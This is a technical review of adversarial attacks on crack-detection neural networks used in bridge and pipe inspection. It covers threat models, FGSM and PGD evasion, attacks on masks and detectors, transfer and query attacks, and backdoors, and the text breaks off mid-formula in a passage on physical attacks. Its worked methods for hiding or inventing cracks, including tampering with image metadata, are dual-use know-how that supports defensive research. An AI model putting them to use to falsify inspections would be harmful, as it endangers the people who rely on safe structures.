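# Adversarial attacks on crack-detection models in industrial inspection, and the defences against them

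## How crack-detection models work and what counts as an attack on one

Crack detection is the part of structural inspection that finds fractures in the surface of a bridge, road, pipe or machine part. A crack is often the first visible sign of damage, and an untreated crack in reinforced concrete can let in water and speed up corrosion of the steel inside. Inspectors traditionally find cracks by eye and measure them with a gauge or a printed comparator card. This work is slow, can require hanging off the side of a bridge, and may produce different results from different inspectors. Many inspection images now come from cameras on phones, vehicles and drones, and neural networks (programs that learn a task from labelled examples) search them for cracks. Such a network, called a crack detector, takes an image of a surface and outputs whether, or where, it shows a crack. Much of the published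 work deals with concrete and asphalt, but one image collection used in *Bridging the Geometry Mismatch* (2026) also covers metal surfaces, generator blades and underground pipelines. Crack detectors are also used in nuclear inspection.

An attack on a crack detector is a deliberate change to the surface, the image, the training data or the model, meant to produce a wrong output. A stain that sets off a false alarm is an ordinary error unless someone painted it on for that purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also excludes plain inaccuracy.

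### From photograph to repair decision

Crack detectors come in three forms, which differ in how detailed their output is. The simplest is a classifier, which gives a whole image a score between 0 and 1 for "crack". The operator picks a threshold, and every image that scores above it counts as cracked. A classifier doesn't show where in the image the crack is, so engineers cut a large photograph into small square tiles, classify each tile and arrange the results in a grid to get a coarse map of where the cracks run.

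An object detector draws a rectangle around each crack. König, Jenkins and colleagues (2022), in *What's Cracking?*, a review of the field, point out that rectangles suit cracks badly because most of the area inside may contain no crack. For example, a diagonal crack 3 pixels wide and 200 long needs a box of about 141 by 141 pixels and fills only 3% of it. In tests on photographs of drilled rock cores, the popular detector YOLOv11 also missed faint cracks in dark rock and split some continuous cracks into several detections (*Automated Borehole Core Analysis with Report-Derived Weak Labels and Supervised Crack Segmentation*, 2026).

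Segmentation labels every pixel as crack or background. The output is a mask, a black-and-white picture of the crack. Making a mask for training can take a person several minutes per image, but an engineer can measure a crack's width from one, and repair rules depend on width.

Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026), in *Inspect Any Crack*, built a complete chain around a segmentation model, so it is possible to follow one image the whole way. They photographed cracked concrete with an iPhone from 20 cm. The model produced a mask. Software then closed small gaps in the mask, deleted specks of a few pixels and thinned the rest to a centreline. At each point on the centreline, the width of the crack is twice the distance to the nearest background pixel. That gives a width in pixels. To convert it to millimetres, the software needs the size of one pixel on the concrete, r, which it computes from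 the camera distance d in millimetres, the focal length f that the phone writes into the image file (as its 35 mm equivalent), and the number of pixels N along the short side of the sensor:

r ≈ 25.96 × d / (f × N) = 25.96 × 200 / (24 × 3,024) ≈ 0.072 mm

The last step is a severity score from 0 to 100, which combines the largest width W in millimetres with ρ, the share of the image that the crack network spans:

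severity = 100 × W / (W + 0.5) × (1 + ρ) / 2

A score above 40 means "Critical", and one between 20 and 40 means "Medium". The computed widths differed from calliper measurements by an average of 7.33% at 41 points.

One of their ten test cracks had a maximum width of 1.61 mm and scored 39.3, just inside "Medium". By the same formula, a width of 1.74 mm would have made it "Critical", a difference of less than two pixels in the photograph. Near a threshold, an attacker can therefore change the decision by making the mask slightly thinner or thicker, without erasing the crack. An attacker could also change the stored focal length. Halving it doubles every measured crack width, even when the model's mask is correct. Rostami and colleagues include a partial check, designed for calibration errors rather than attacks. When the picture includes an object of known length, the system triggers a review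 if the scale based on that object and the scale based on the focal length differ by more than 10%.

### Why cracks are hard

Crack detectors make many errors even when nobody is attacking them. The model in that chain was tested on OmniCrack30k, a collection of about 30,000 images from more than 20 datasets. It found 61% of the crack pixels in the test images, and 36% of the pixels it marked as crack were background.

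Much of the difficulty in detecting cracks comes from the cracks themselves. Early cracks are thin and faint, and *Robust Lightweight Crack Classification for Real-Time UAV Bridge Inspection* (2026) lists scratches, water stains and the natural texture of a bridge deck as easy to confuse with them. Joints and slab edges also form long narrow lines, as do weld edges on steel. Cracks have no standard shape for a model to learn, because they bend and branch as the material gives way. They aren't always darker than their surroundings either, and König and colleagues show examples of this on which both older image-processing methods and neural networks fail. Image quality also varies, and Rostami, Chen and Hosseini, in *Deep Learning for Automated Crack Recognition* (2025), cite uneven lighting, noise and motion blur in images from drones and other inspection devices.

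Crack measurements become less accurate as the camera moves farther away. *Inspect Any Crack* reports measurements of a single 1.5 mm crack photographed from eleven distances. Up to 30 cm, the computed width stayed within about 1.3% of the calliper value. At 40 cm it was 35% too large. At 120 cm it was four times too large, and the mask covered only part of the crack, in four disconnected pieces.

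Crack pixels are also rare, even in images of cracks, making up 1.9% of an image on average in OmniCrack30k. Some datasets mark only a one-pixel-wide centreline, which typically brings the share below 1%. According to *CrackSegFlow* (2026), this imbalance leads to more missed hairline cracks and more false alarms from surface texture.

All this plausibly helps an attacker, who would have little to erase when a crack is a faint line a few pixels wide, and could create a false crack by altering the crack-like marks already on the surface.

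### SDNET2018, an example dataset

Dorafshan, Thomas and Maguire (2018) published *SDNET2018*, one of the standard collections for training and testing classifiers. They took 230 photographs of concrete at Utah State University (54 of bridge decks, 72 of walls, 104 of pavements) and cut them into 56,092 tiles of 256 × 256 pixels, each labelled "cracked" or "uncracked". They deliberately kept shadows, stains, joints, edges, holes and debris in the pictures. The cracks are 0.06 mm to 25 mm wide.

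Each photograph covers about a metre of concrete with 4,068 pixels, so one pixel spans roughly 0.25 mm. The narrowest cracks are therefore about a quarter of a pixel wide and can show up only as a slight darkening. *Inspect Any Crack* recommends pixels no larger than 0.08 mm, about a third of the size used here, for measuring crack width.

Dorafshan and colleagues tested AlexNet, an early image network, in two training modes. The table compares its accuracy in the better mode with that of a program that always answers "uncracked", which can be calculated from the tile counts.

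| Surface | Tiles | Cracked tiles | Always answering "uncracked" | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge decks | 13,620 | 2,025 | 85.1% | 91.9% |
| Walls | 18,138 | 3,851 | 78.8% | 89.3% |
| Pavements | 24,334 | 2,608 | 89.3% | 95.5% |

An accuracy of 92% on bridge decks sounds good until one sees that a program with no model in it gets 85%.

The dataset has other limits. It has no masks, so *Automatic bridge crack detections* traced the cracks in 2,025 bridge-deck tiles by hand. Some of its labels are wrong. *Assessment of Cracking Development in Concrete Precast Crane Beams* notes that most of the images were taken under controlled conditions, so they may not represent what an inspector sees outdoors. Because many tiles come from the same photograph, a random split can put neighbouring pieces of one wall in both the training and test sets, which may inflate the test results. *TinyML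 pipeline for efficient crack classification in UAV-based structural health inspections* avoids this by splitting the original photographs instead of the tiles.

### Measuring errors, with and without an attacker

Measures of a crack detector's performance use four counts. A true positive (TP) is a crack that the model reports, and a false negative (FN) is a crack that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a report of a crack where there is none, and a true negative (TN) is an uncracked area that the model does not flag. The counts may be of images, tiles or pixels.

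| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | share of real cracks that the model fails to report |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of sound surface that it reports as cracked |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | overlap of the predicted and true crack, divided by the area that the two cover together |
| Attack success rate | successful attacks / attacked inputs | share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wanted |

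*An Adaptive Structural Learning of Deep Belief Network for Image-based Crack Detection* (Kamada, Iwasaki and Ichimura, 2020) reports a model that, on the bridge decks of SDNET2018, missed 7 of 191 cracked tiles (a miss rate of 3.7%) and raised an alarm on 64 of 1,834 uncracked ones (a false-alarm rate of 3.5%). The two rates are almost equal, but because cracked tiles are rare, 64 of the model's 248 alarms were false, about one in four.

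Plain accuracy, the share of pixels labelled correctly, is close to useless for masks. A crack 3 pixels wide and 200 long fills 600 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. A model that labels every pixel as background gets the other 49,576 right, so its accuracy is 98.8% even though its miss rate is 100% and its crack IoU is 0.

In *CrackGAN*, Zhang, Zhang and Cheng (2019) trained an ordinary segmentation network on industrial pavement photographs. The training error quickly became very low, but the trained network returned blank masks for images of cracked pavement. They named this the "All Black" problem.

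Some researchers compute IoU for crack and background separately and report the mean. In the example above, the background IoU is 98.8% and the crack IoU is 0, so a model that outputs a blank mask scores 49.4%. *A Case Study on Energy-Efficient Edge AI Crack Segmentation* (2026) therefore adds a second average, weighted 0.932 for crack and 0.068 for background. With those weights, the blank mask scores 6.7%.

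Crack IoU has the opposite weakness, because it can make a usable mask look bad. If a perfect mask of the 3-pixel crack shifts sideways by one pixel, the overlap falls to 400 pixels and the combined area grows to 800. The IoU drops to 50%, even though the mask still shows the crack clearly. The best model in the *Inspect Any Crack* comparison reached 51.5% on OmniCrack30k, which is not as poor as it sounds. For the same reason, an attack that halves the IoU hasn't necessarily hidden any of the crack, so the miss rate has to be checked too. Some teams reduce the problem by accepting any predicted pixel within two or five pixels of the true crack, but König and colleagues object that a model can then score better by drawing thicker cracks.

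An attack success rate depends on which images the denominator includes. Suppose a model misses 10 of 100 cracked images before an attack and 64 afterwards, including the same 10. The attack success rate is 64% over all 100 images, but 60% over the 90 that the model got right before the attack. Either convention is defensible, but success rates from papers that use different conventions should not be compared.

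### The attacker

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can reach. Someone attacking an inspection system may want to hide a crack, invent one, or make the system useless. An owner facing a repair bill has a reason to hide cracks, and a contractor who gets paid for repairs has a reason to invent them. Vassilev and colleagues class hiding and inventing cracks as integrity violations, meaning that the system keeps running but gives the answer the attacker chose. They call making the system useless an availability breakdown. Invented cracks can also lead to this, since an inspector who gets fifty a day may well stop reading the alarms. Their taxonomy also covers theft of the training data or the model, which does not change the inspection result.

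An evasion attack changes the input of a trained model to make its output wrong. The method depends on what the attacker can reach. Someone with access only to the scene can mark, cover or light the surface. This doesn't require breaking into a computer, but the change has to work at different distances, at different angles and in different lighting. Someone who can alter the image file between the camera and the model can control every pixel exactly.

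An attacker with access to the training data can carry out a poisoning attack by adding or changing training examples so that the resulting model makes errors. A backdoor is a poisoning attack in which the model behaves normally unless the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. It is usually harder to carry out, because the attacker has to place the trigger in both the training data and, later, the image being inspected.

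The remaining way to attack a model is to edit or replace its file, which changes the model's parameters directly. This is more plausible than it may seem, because few inspection teams train a model from scratch. Rostami and colleagues started from SAM 2, a general segmentation model, and adjusted 29,800 of its 38.9 million parameters, leaving more than 99.9% of them unchanged. Reusing a model this way is sensible engineering, and nothing suggests that the SAM 2 file was tampered with, but the crack detector's safety depends on that file.

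A white-box attack assumes that the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture, parameters and training data. A black-box attack works without access to the model's internals, though the attacker may be able to submit images and see the results. Vassilev and colleagues call the many cases in between gray-box. White-box attacks are mainly used to test the worst case, which may be realistic for crack detectors because so many teams build on the same public datasets and downloadable models. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows which defence is in place and designs the attack to get around it.

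An attacker doesn't need mathematics to do any of this. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Researchers found 100 evasion attempts among the 4,600 uncertain cases its operators had on file. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. This evidence is about web pages, but a photograph of a weld would be just as easy to blur.

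### How large a change the attacker may make

With no limit on the change, evasion is trivial: paste in a picture of a different wall. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), the largest change to an image that an attack may make under a stated measure of size. Let x be the original image as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, x′ the attacked image, and δ = x′ − x the difference. Two measures are common:

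L∞: the largest |δᵢ| over all values i must not exceed ε

L2: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) must not exceed ε

Under an L∞ limit, an attacker can change any number of values, but each only by up to a fixed amount. An L2 limit caps the overall size of the change, which the attacker can spread thinly or concentrate in one place.

The difference between the L∞ and L2 measures is large for something as small as a crack. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, every value may move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. If all of them move by the full amount, the change has an L2 size of about 12.2 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker with that L2 budget could instead change only the 600 pixels of a crack, moving each of their values by 73 steps, which is enough to paint over many cracks completely. Readers therefore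 need to know both the measure and the scale of the pixel values to interpret a figure for ε.

Even a small budget can let an attacker hide a hairline crack from people, although such budgets are usually assumed to leave what a person sees unchanged. Under the L∞ budget of 8 steps, an attacker can lighten the crack by 8 and darken the concrete around it by 8, which erases any crack that differs from its surroundings by 16 steps or less. This still counts as a miss because the bridge still has the crack, but a person could catch it only by checking the original photograph or the bridge.

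Neither measure suits attacks on the scene very well. A strip of tape changes a few pixels by a large amount, so the size and position of the altered patch are more informative for such attacks.

### Two other meanings of "adversarial"

Researchers call attacks on models "adversarial attacks" and the altered inputs "adversarial examples". Searching for these terms together with "crack" also turns up papers about generative adversarial networks (GANs), which involve no attacker. In a GAN, two networks are trained against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Zhang and colleagues used a GAN to fix their All Black problem. They gave the discriminator only crack masks as real examples, so a blank mask counted as a fake and the generator had to draw cracks. Other teams use GANs to produce extra training images.

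Kamada and colleagues use "adversarial examples" in yet another sense, for tiles in SDNET2018 that carry the wrong label, although nobody altered those tiles to cause an error. "Adversarial training" is the easiest phrase to misread. In work on attacks, it means training a model on attacked images with their correct labels, not training a GAN.

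## Small pixel changes that hide or invent cracks

Someone who can edit an image file between the camera and the crack detector can make the detector miss a visible crack, or report one on sound concrete, with changes too small for a person to notice. The detector computes its answer from more than a hundred thousand pixel values. A tiny change to one of them has almost no effect, but tiny changes to all of them, each chosen to push the answer in the same direction, can together change it.

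### How tiny changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, the simplest kind of model. It multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ and adds the results to a constant b:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The formula p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score s into a probability of "crack", so a score of 0 means 50%.

A colour tile of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.001, ignoring their signs, and the attacker may change every value by up to two steps (ε = 2/255). To hide a crack, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. All the changes then pull the score down, by a total of

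ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = 2/255 × 150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 1.18

Small pixel changes lower a cracked tile's score from +1.0 (probability 0.73) to −0.18 (0.46), so a classifier with a probability threshold of 0.5 no longer reports the crack. Reversing the sign of each change raises a sound tile's score from −1.0 (0.27) to +0.18 (0.54), and the classifier reports a crack that isn't there.

Any inspector would still see the crack after the attack. If it was 40 brightness steps darker than the surrounding concrete before, it is at least 36 steps darker afterwards.

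Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because its effects mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.001 and each value goes up or down by two steps at random, the score typically moves by about 0.003, almost 400 times less than under the attack. A crack detector that works well with a noisy camera may therefore still be easy to attack.

With a budget of 8/255, the cracked tile's score falls to −3.7, and the predicted probability of a crack falls to about 2%. The classifier is now confidently wrong, so a rule that sends only tiles with uncertain predictions to a human reviewer wouldn't catch the error.

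### FGSM and PGD

In a neural network, the gradient replaces the weights of the linear example. It has one number per pixel value, which gives how fast the output would change if that value rose slightly. These numbers differ from image to image, so they can stand in for the weights only close to the original image.

To train a network, software computes a loss L, which measures how wrong the output is given the correct label y, and uses the gradient of L to adjust the network's parameters so that the loss gets smaller. A white-box attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to make the loss larger.

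The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, and the sign function replaces each of its numbers with +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves up or down by the full budget ε. On the linear classifier, this gives the same attack as above. On a neural network it can go wrong, because the gradient changes with the image and FGSM measures it only at the start. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, call the method very efficient but rather inaccurate.

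Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and measures the gradient again before each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

"Proj" is the projection, which moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit. For example, with an ε of 2 and an α of 1, a pixel that starts at 100 on the 0 to 255 scale may go to 101 and then 102. A third increase would make it 103, so the projection returns it to 102. If the gradient has changed sign by then, the value goes back to 101 instead. PGD can therefore reverse an earlier change, which FGSM can't.

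The amount of computation grows with the number of steps, since each step needs a new gradient. The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* notes this but describes PGD as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone.

Both methods also have a targeted version, in which the attacker picks a wrong answer y′ and changes the pixels to lower the loss for that answer. A classifier with only two labels, "cracked" and "uncracked", has just one wrong answer for each image, so targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal, but the choice between them matters much more when the model outputs a mask.

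### Attacks on masks and boxes

A segmentation model makes a separate decision for every pixel, 50,176 of them in a 224 × 224 image. The attacker has to overturn many of these at once with a single change to the image. The usual starting point is to run FGSM or PGD on the loss averaged over all pixels:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log(probability that the model gives to the correct label of pixel j)

For cracks, this average is a poor guide to what an attacker wants because it counts all pixels equally. The 600-pixel crack in the earlier example leaves 49,576 pixels of background, about 83 times as many. An attack that simply raises the average will probably scatter false cracks over sound concrete and may leave the real one in the mask. An attacker who wants to hide the crack would do better to run the targeted version with a blank mask as the chosen answer, or to count the loss only at the crack pixels.

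An attack that maximises the average loss can also waste effort on pixels that are already wrong. In a two-class mask, a pixel whose correct label has a probability of 0.4 is already wrong and adds 0.9 to the summed loss. Pushing that probability down to 0.001 raises the pixel's share to 6.9 without changing the mask, while a neighbouring pixel at 0.6 may still be right. Researchers have therefore designed attacks for segmentation, including SegPGD, a version of PGD by Gu and colleagues. A more recent attack, EroSeg, is based on a link between the model's confidence in a pixel and how vulnerable that pixel is. It raises a threshold from step to step so that the perturbation gradually spreads through the image. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) reports that EroSeg beat existing attacks on two segmentation networks, tested on street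 scenes and everyday photographs.

The change needed can be extremely small. Halmosi and Jelasity attacked a normally trained network on a randomly chosen street photograph, using a method that looks for the smallest change that does a given amount of damage. The network mislabelled 99.18% of the pixels, though no pixel value had moved by more than 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.28 of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Halmosi and Jelasity put the limit of what people can see at about 0.015, or four steps. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so saving the attacked picture in one would round the change away. An attacker would have to insert the change after the software has loaded the image, or use a somewhat larger one that survives rounding.

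An attacker can hide the 600-pixel crack completely with a pixel error of 1.2%, so 99% would be a strange aim. Even less may be enough, because measuring software such as that of Rostami and colleagues deletes specks of a few pixels, which the attacker can therefore leave behind. These specks must be far enough apart, however, because the same software closes small gaps.

If a detector checks an image tile by tile, an attacker must fool it on many tiles to hide a long crack, but on only one to invent a crack. Suppose an attack succeeds on 90% of tiles and the crack runs through 20 of them. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of hiding all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A few tiles that the detector still flags would show an inspector where to look, although the crack would appear shorter on the map than it is.

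Object detectors draw boxes around the objects they find. Their loss usually has separate terms for whether a box contains an object, where the box lies and what the object is, and an attacker can target any of these terms. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) sort attacks by result in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*. Two of their categories apply directly to cracks. Vanishing attacks remove objects from the output, and fabrication attacks add objects that don't exist.

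Fabrication attacks often exploit a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression. A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for one object, and this step keeps the best one and deletes the others. An attack called Daedalus shrinks the boxes until they no longer overlap, so the step deletes almost nothing and the image fills with false detections. Another, PhantomSponges, applies the same perturbation to every image and creates so many extra boxes that the detector also slows down. An attacker could use such methods to try to make an inspection system useless.

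### Attacks without access to the model

FGSM and PGD need the model's gradient. An attacker who can only submit images and read the scores can estimate the gradient by raising each pixel value slightly, one at a time, and measuring how the score changes. For a tile with 150,528 pixel values, this naive method takes 150,529 submissions per gradient, one for the original image and one for each value.

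Practical query attacks use smarter search methods. The one-pixel attack, which the 2021 survey describes, uses differential evolution to find a single pixel to change. This method keeps a pool of candidate changes, combines them and retains the ones that work best, without computing a gradient. The same search works with larger changes, which seem better suited than one pixel to attacking a crack that runs across a whole tile.

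The obvious defence is to limit how many images a user can submit to the crack detector. Guo and colleagues argued in 2019 that such a limit easily defeats any attack that needs many thousands of queries. The limit helps when the detector runs on the owner's server, but not when the attacker has a copy of the inspection software, for example because a contractor uses the same product.

A transfer attack is built without querying the real model. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute, runs FGSM or PGD on it, and submits the resulting image to the real model. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) describes this process for medical images. It works if the two models rely on similar features. Some attacks combine transfer with queries. EBAD, one of the attacks in the 2026 detector benchmark, builds a perturbation on several substitutes and then adjusts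 it based on the real model's response.

Perturbations made for one model can fail to transfer even to a near-identical one. Winter and colleagues used an older attack, TOG, to perturb images against one implementation of the detector YOLOv3. That implementation's mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100% that measures how well a detector finds objects, places their boxes and names them, fell from 78.7% to 1.9%. On another implementation, the same images reduced mAP only from 75.8% to 59.5%.

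Newer attacks transfer much better. For the main benchmark, Winter and colleagues used seven detectors trained on everyday photographs. The most effective attack was OSFD, which weakens the features a detector relies on most and strengthens those around them. It changed each pixel value by at most 7 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table shows the percentage of its original mAP that each detector lost, for each model used to create the attack.

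| Detector attacked | Network that processes the image | Made on YOLOv3 | Made on Faster R-CNN | Made on Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | convolutional | 91.3 (white-box) | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | convolutional | 90.7 | 95.7 (white-box) | 89.8 |
| FCOS | convolutional | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| YOLOX | convolutional | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DETR | convolutional, followed by a transformer | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
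| Mask R-CNN | transformer (Swin-T) | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 (white-box) |
| DINO | transformer (Swin-L) | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

A convolutional network scans the image with small filters, while a transformer relates distant parts of the image to one another. Winter and colleagues' results support the claim that modern attacks transfer poorly to DINO, but not their broader conclusion that this is true of transformer-based detectors. DETR contains a transformer and lost about 90% of its mAP. Mask R-CNN, which processes the image with a transformer, lost 78% to 86% to attacks made on other models. Even DINO lost 40% when the attacks were made on a model that also had a Swin transformer.

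The weaker attacks don't show a consistent difference between convolutional and transformer networks either. EBAD reduced the mAP of the transformer-based Mask R-CNN by about 17%, but reduced that of the convolutional YOLOX by only 11% to 12%. Winter and colleagues suggest that YOLOX and DINO may do better partly because no attack in the benchmark was generated using either model. An inspection team shouldn't expect protection from replacing a convolutional crack detector with a transformer, particularly if the attacker can download a similar model.

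OSFD took 44 seconds per image on one graphics card. At that speed, an attacker could process all 2,025 cracked bridge-deck tiles in SDNET2018 in about a day.

Resizing an attacked image can also weaken the attack. Winter and colleagues tested AFOG, an attack made directly on the detector DETR. It reduced DETR's mAP to 13.2% on images kept at the size AFOG had processed, but the mAP was 66.6% when they resized the same attacked images to their original dimensions. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) had already found that adversarial examples lose some of their effect at other scales, and that attacks made on networks that process an image at several scales transfer better. An attacker who doesn't know how an inspection system cuts and resizes its photographs therefore has a reason to use such a network as the substitute.

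Crack detectors that reuse parts of public models may be even easier to attack. Halmosi and Jelasity describe an attack, CIRA, that targets only the backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features. It pushes those features in a random direction and doesn't use the final mask. Crack detectors often take their backbone from a public model, as Rostami and colleagues did with SAM 2. Someone with the public model could try this attack without access to the crack detector. This is an inference from how the attack works, not a tested result on cracks.

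### Evidence from cracks and other structural data

There seems to be no published study that attacks a crack classifier or segmenter by altering pixels and reports the dataset, the size of the change (ε) and the resulting miss rate. The mathematics of these attacks applies to crack detectors as it does to other neural networks, so it would be surprising if they were immune. But we don't know how small a change is enough or how often it works on cracks, and we can't infer either from the figures for street scenes.

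Bischof, Scheidegger and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Image Generation for adversarially robust and interpretable Classifiers*, come closest to testing projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks on a crack classifier. They trained a generator to alter an image as little as possible while moving it into the opposite class, from damaged to undamaged or the reverse. The classifier had to sort images into undamaged, damaged and fake. They report improved robustness to PGD, but they tested this only on photographs of apples, some with worm damage. They used 458 photographs of concrete to check which area the classifier relies on. The difference between an original and its altered version shows this area, which they compared with the true crack.

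Anyone who runs the missing experiment on SDNET2018 will have to check the labels first. The model of Kamada and colleagues disagreed with the labels on roughly 4% of images, and experts judged about half of those images to be wrongly labelled. If an image without a crack is labelled "cracked" and the model agrees, an attack that changes the model's answer to "uncracked" would count as a success even though it corrected an error.

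An older demonstration comes from a neighbouring field, vibration-based structural monitoring. In *On the vulnerability of data-driven structural health monitoring models to adversarial attack* (2021), Champneys, Green and colleagues say that nobody had directly examined such attacks in this field before. They used recordings from a three-storey test structure at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A shaker moved the base, and sensors measured the acceleration of each storey. A bumper between the second and third storeys simulated damage, and a smaller gap represented worse damage. Eight of the 17 recorded states counted as damaged. The other nine counted as undamaged, including some with added weight or softened columns.

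The classifier was a small neural network that took 1,640 numbers describing how the structure responds at different frequencies. On 500 unseen examples, it missed no damage and raised two false alarms.

For the white-box attack, they trained a second network to alter the signals before they reached the classifier. It first learned to copy its input. It then learned to make the classifier call damaged structures healthy and healthy ones badly damaged, with a penalty for straying from the original signal:

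attack loss = error against the attacker's chosen label + λ × mean squared change to the signal

FGSM and PGD compute a new change for each input, but the attack network can alter any signal without further optimisation, so an attacker could leave it running on a live sensor feed. With λ set to 1, it made the classifier miss all but one of the damaged examples (99.58%) and raise a false alarm on every undamaged one.

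This experiment had no perturbation budget. Champneys and colleagues judged by eye whether the altered signals still looked like the originals, and saw a difference in the signals that hid damage. The 99.58% therefore can't be compared with a miss rate at a fixed ε.

Another attack did not use gradients. A compression network reduced each signal to ten numbers, and differential evolution searched for a single transformation of those numbers that would fool the classifier. The transformation worked in almost every case, but the altered signals looked more like the attacker's target class than the true one, so an engineer would probably have noticed. Attacking examples one at a time and selecting the best results produced more convincing signals.

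The search tried 100 transformations in each of 100 rounds and was repeated ten times, so about 100,000 candidates had to be run through the classifier. Champneys and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues' objection about query limits, which applies to their own attack. They consider white-box attacks more realistic for structural monitoring anyway, because an insider may have the model and because designs appear in academic papers. They also point out that regulators face a conflict, because requiring manufacturers to disclose how a monitoring system works helps expose poor products but makes white-box attacks easier.

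### Counting attack steps to measure closeness to the boundary

Attack methods appear in crack research as a way to measure how firmly a model has classified an image. Every classifier has a decision boundary, which here separates the inputs it labels cracked from those it labels uncracked. The more steps PGD needs to change an image's label, the further the image probably lies from that boundary.

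Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Geometry-Aware Guided Loss for Deep Crack Recognition* (2022), used this count to improve ordinary accuracy. They divided the network into a part that turns the image into a list of features, F, and a final classifier that decides from those features. Their version of PGD changes the features instead of the pixels:

Fₜ₊₁ = Fₜ + Proj(γ · sign(∇L(Fₜ, y)))

Here γ is the step size, and κ is the number of steps until the classifier gives the wrong answer, up to a fixed maximum. With ResNet50, a common image network, a step on the image took 82 ms. A step on the features took 1 ms because the software doesn't have to work back through the whole network.

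The method also learns an anchor for each class, a point in feature space that should lie as far from the boundary as possible. The anchor moves towards features with a higher κ than its own. The training loss then moves the remaining features, which lie nearer the boundary, towards the anchor. This should leave fewer images near the boundary, where a small difference in texture can change the predicted class. Chen and colleagues report better crack recognition than earlier methods on SDNET2018 and two other datasets, one of which they collected in nuclear power plants.

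*Attack-inspired Calibration Loss for Calibrating Crack Recognition* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that crack classifiers give unreliable confidence scores, too high on some images and too low on others. An owner who wants a person to check the uncertain images needs those scores to be accurate. The paper's attack alters an image step by step and counts the steps until the model's answer changes, whether or not that answer was right. On SDNET2018 and two other crack datasets, answers that took more steps to change were more often correct.

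The first rule considered compared pairs of images and required the one that needed more steps to get the higher confidence. This proved too strict because the step count for a single image can be inaccurate. The final loss compares groups instead: images with high counts should on average get higher confidence than images with low counts.

Neither result shows that the trained model can withstand an attack on its images. Both methods move features, which an attacker can't change directly, and a small change in pixels may move them a long way. Suppose training makes every feature ten times larger and changes nothing else. If the final classifier is linear with no constant term, the score also grows tenfold, so the feature attack needs about ten times as many steps. But any change to the pixels now moves the features ten times as far, so the same attacked images still fool the model.

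The methods also use the attacked features only for counting, not as training examples, so they aren't a form of adversarial training. Pulling features away from the boundary might still make pixel attacks harder. Showing this would require attacking the trained crack detector through its images, with an attack designed around the new loss, and finding a lower miss rate than for an ordinary model at the same ε.

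## Attacks made on the surface or the lighting instead of the image file

Someone who can't access the image file can still attack a crack detector by changing what its camera records. The survey *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022) distinguishes attacks that alter the object, for example with a sticker, from attacks that interfere with the camera. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) treats attacks with light as a separate group. Nearly all the published experiments involve vehicles, people or road signs, and none seems to have tested a crack detector. Light and everyday objects can also trigger a backdoor in a model, but only if its training data was corrupted.

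### Why a physical attack is harder

On a wall, an attacker can't set pixel values directly but has to print the change, and the camera then photographs the print. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, write the image that reaches the model as

x + P2D(D2P(δ))

where δ is the change that the attacker calculated, D2P turns it into a physical object, and P2D turns that object back into pixels. Both steps distort it. A printer can't reproduce every colour, and distance, angle, light, focus and camera noise all affect the photograph.

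Faint pixel changes that work in an image file would rarely work when made on the surface or through the lighting. A passing cloud changes pixel brightness values by more than two steps. At the scale of SDNET2018, a pattern calculated pixel by pixel would also have to line up with the camera to within a fraction of a millimetre.

Attackers therefore make large changes to a small area, and look for a pattern that works in many different views. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. For hiding a crack, the formula is

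δ* = arg min_δ { E_{x,t} [ c(f(A(x, δ, t))) ] + λ · TV(δ) }

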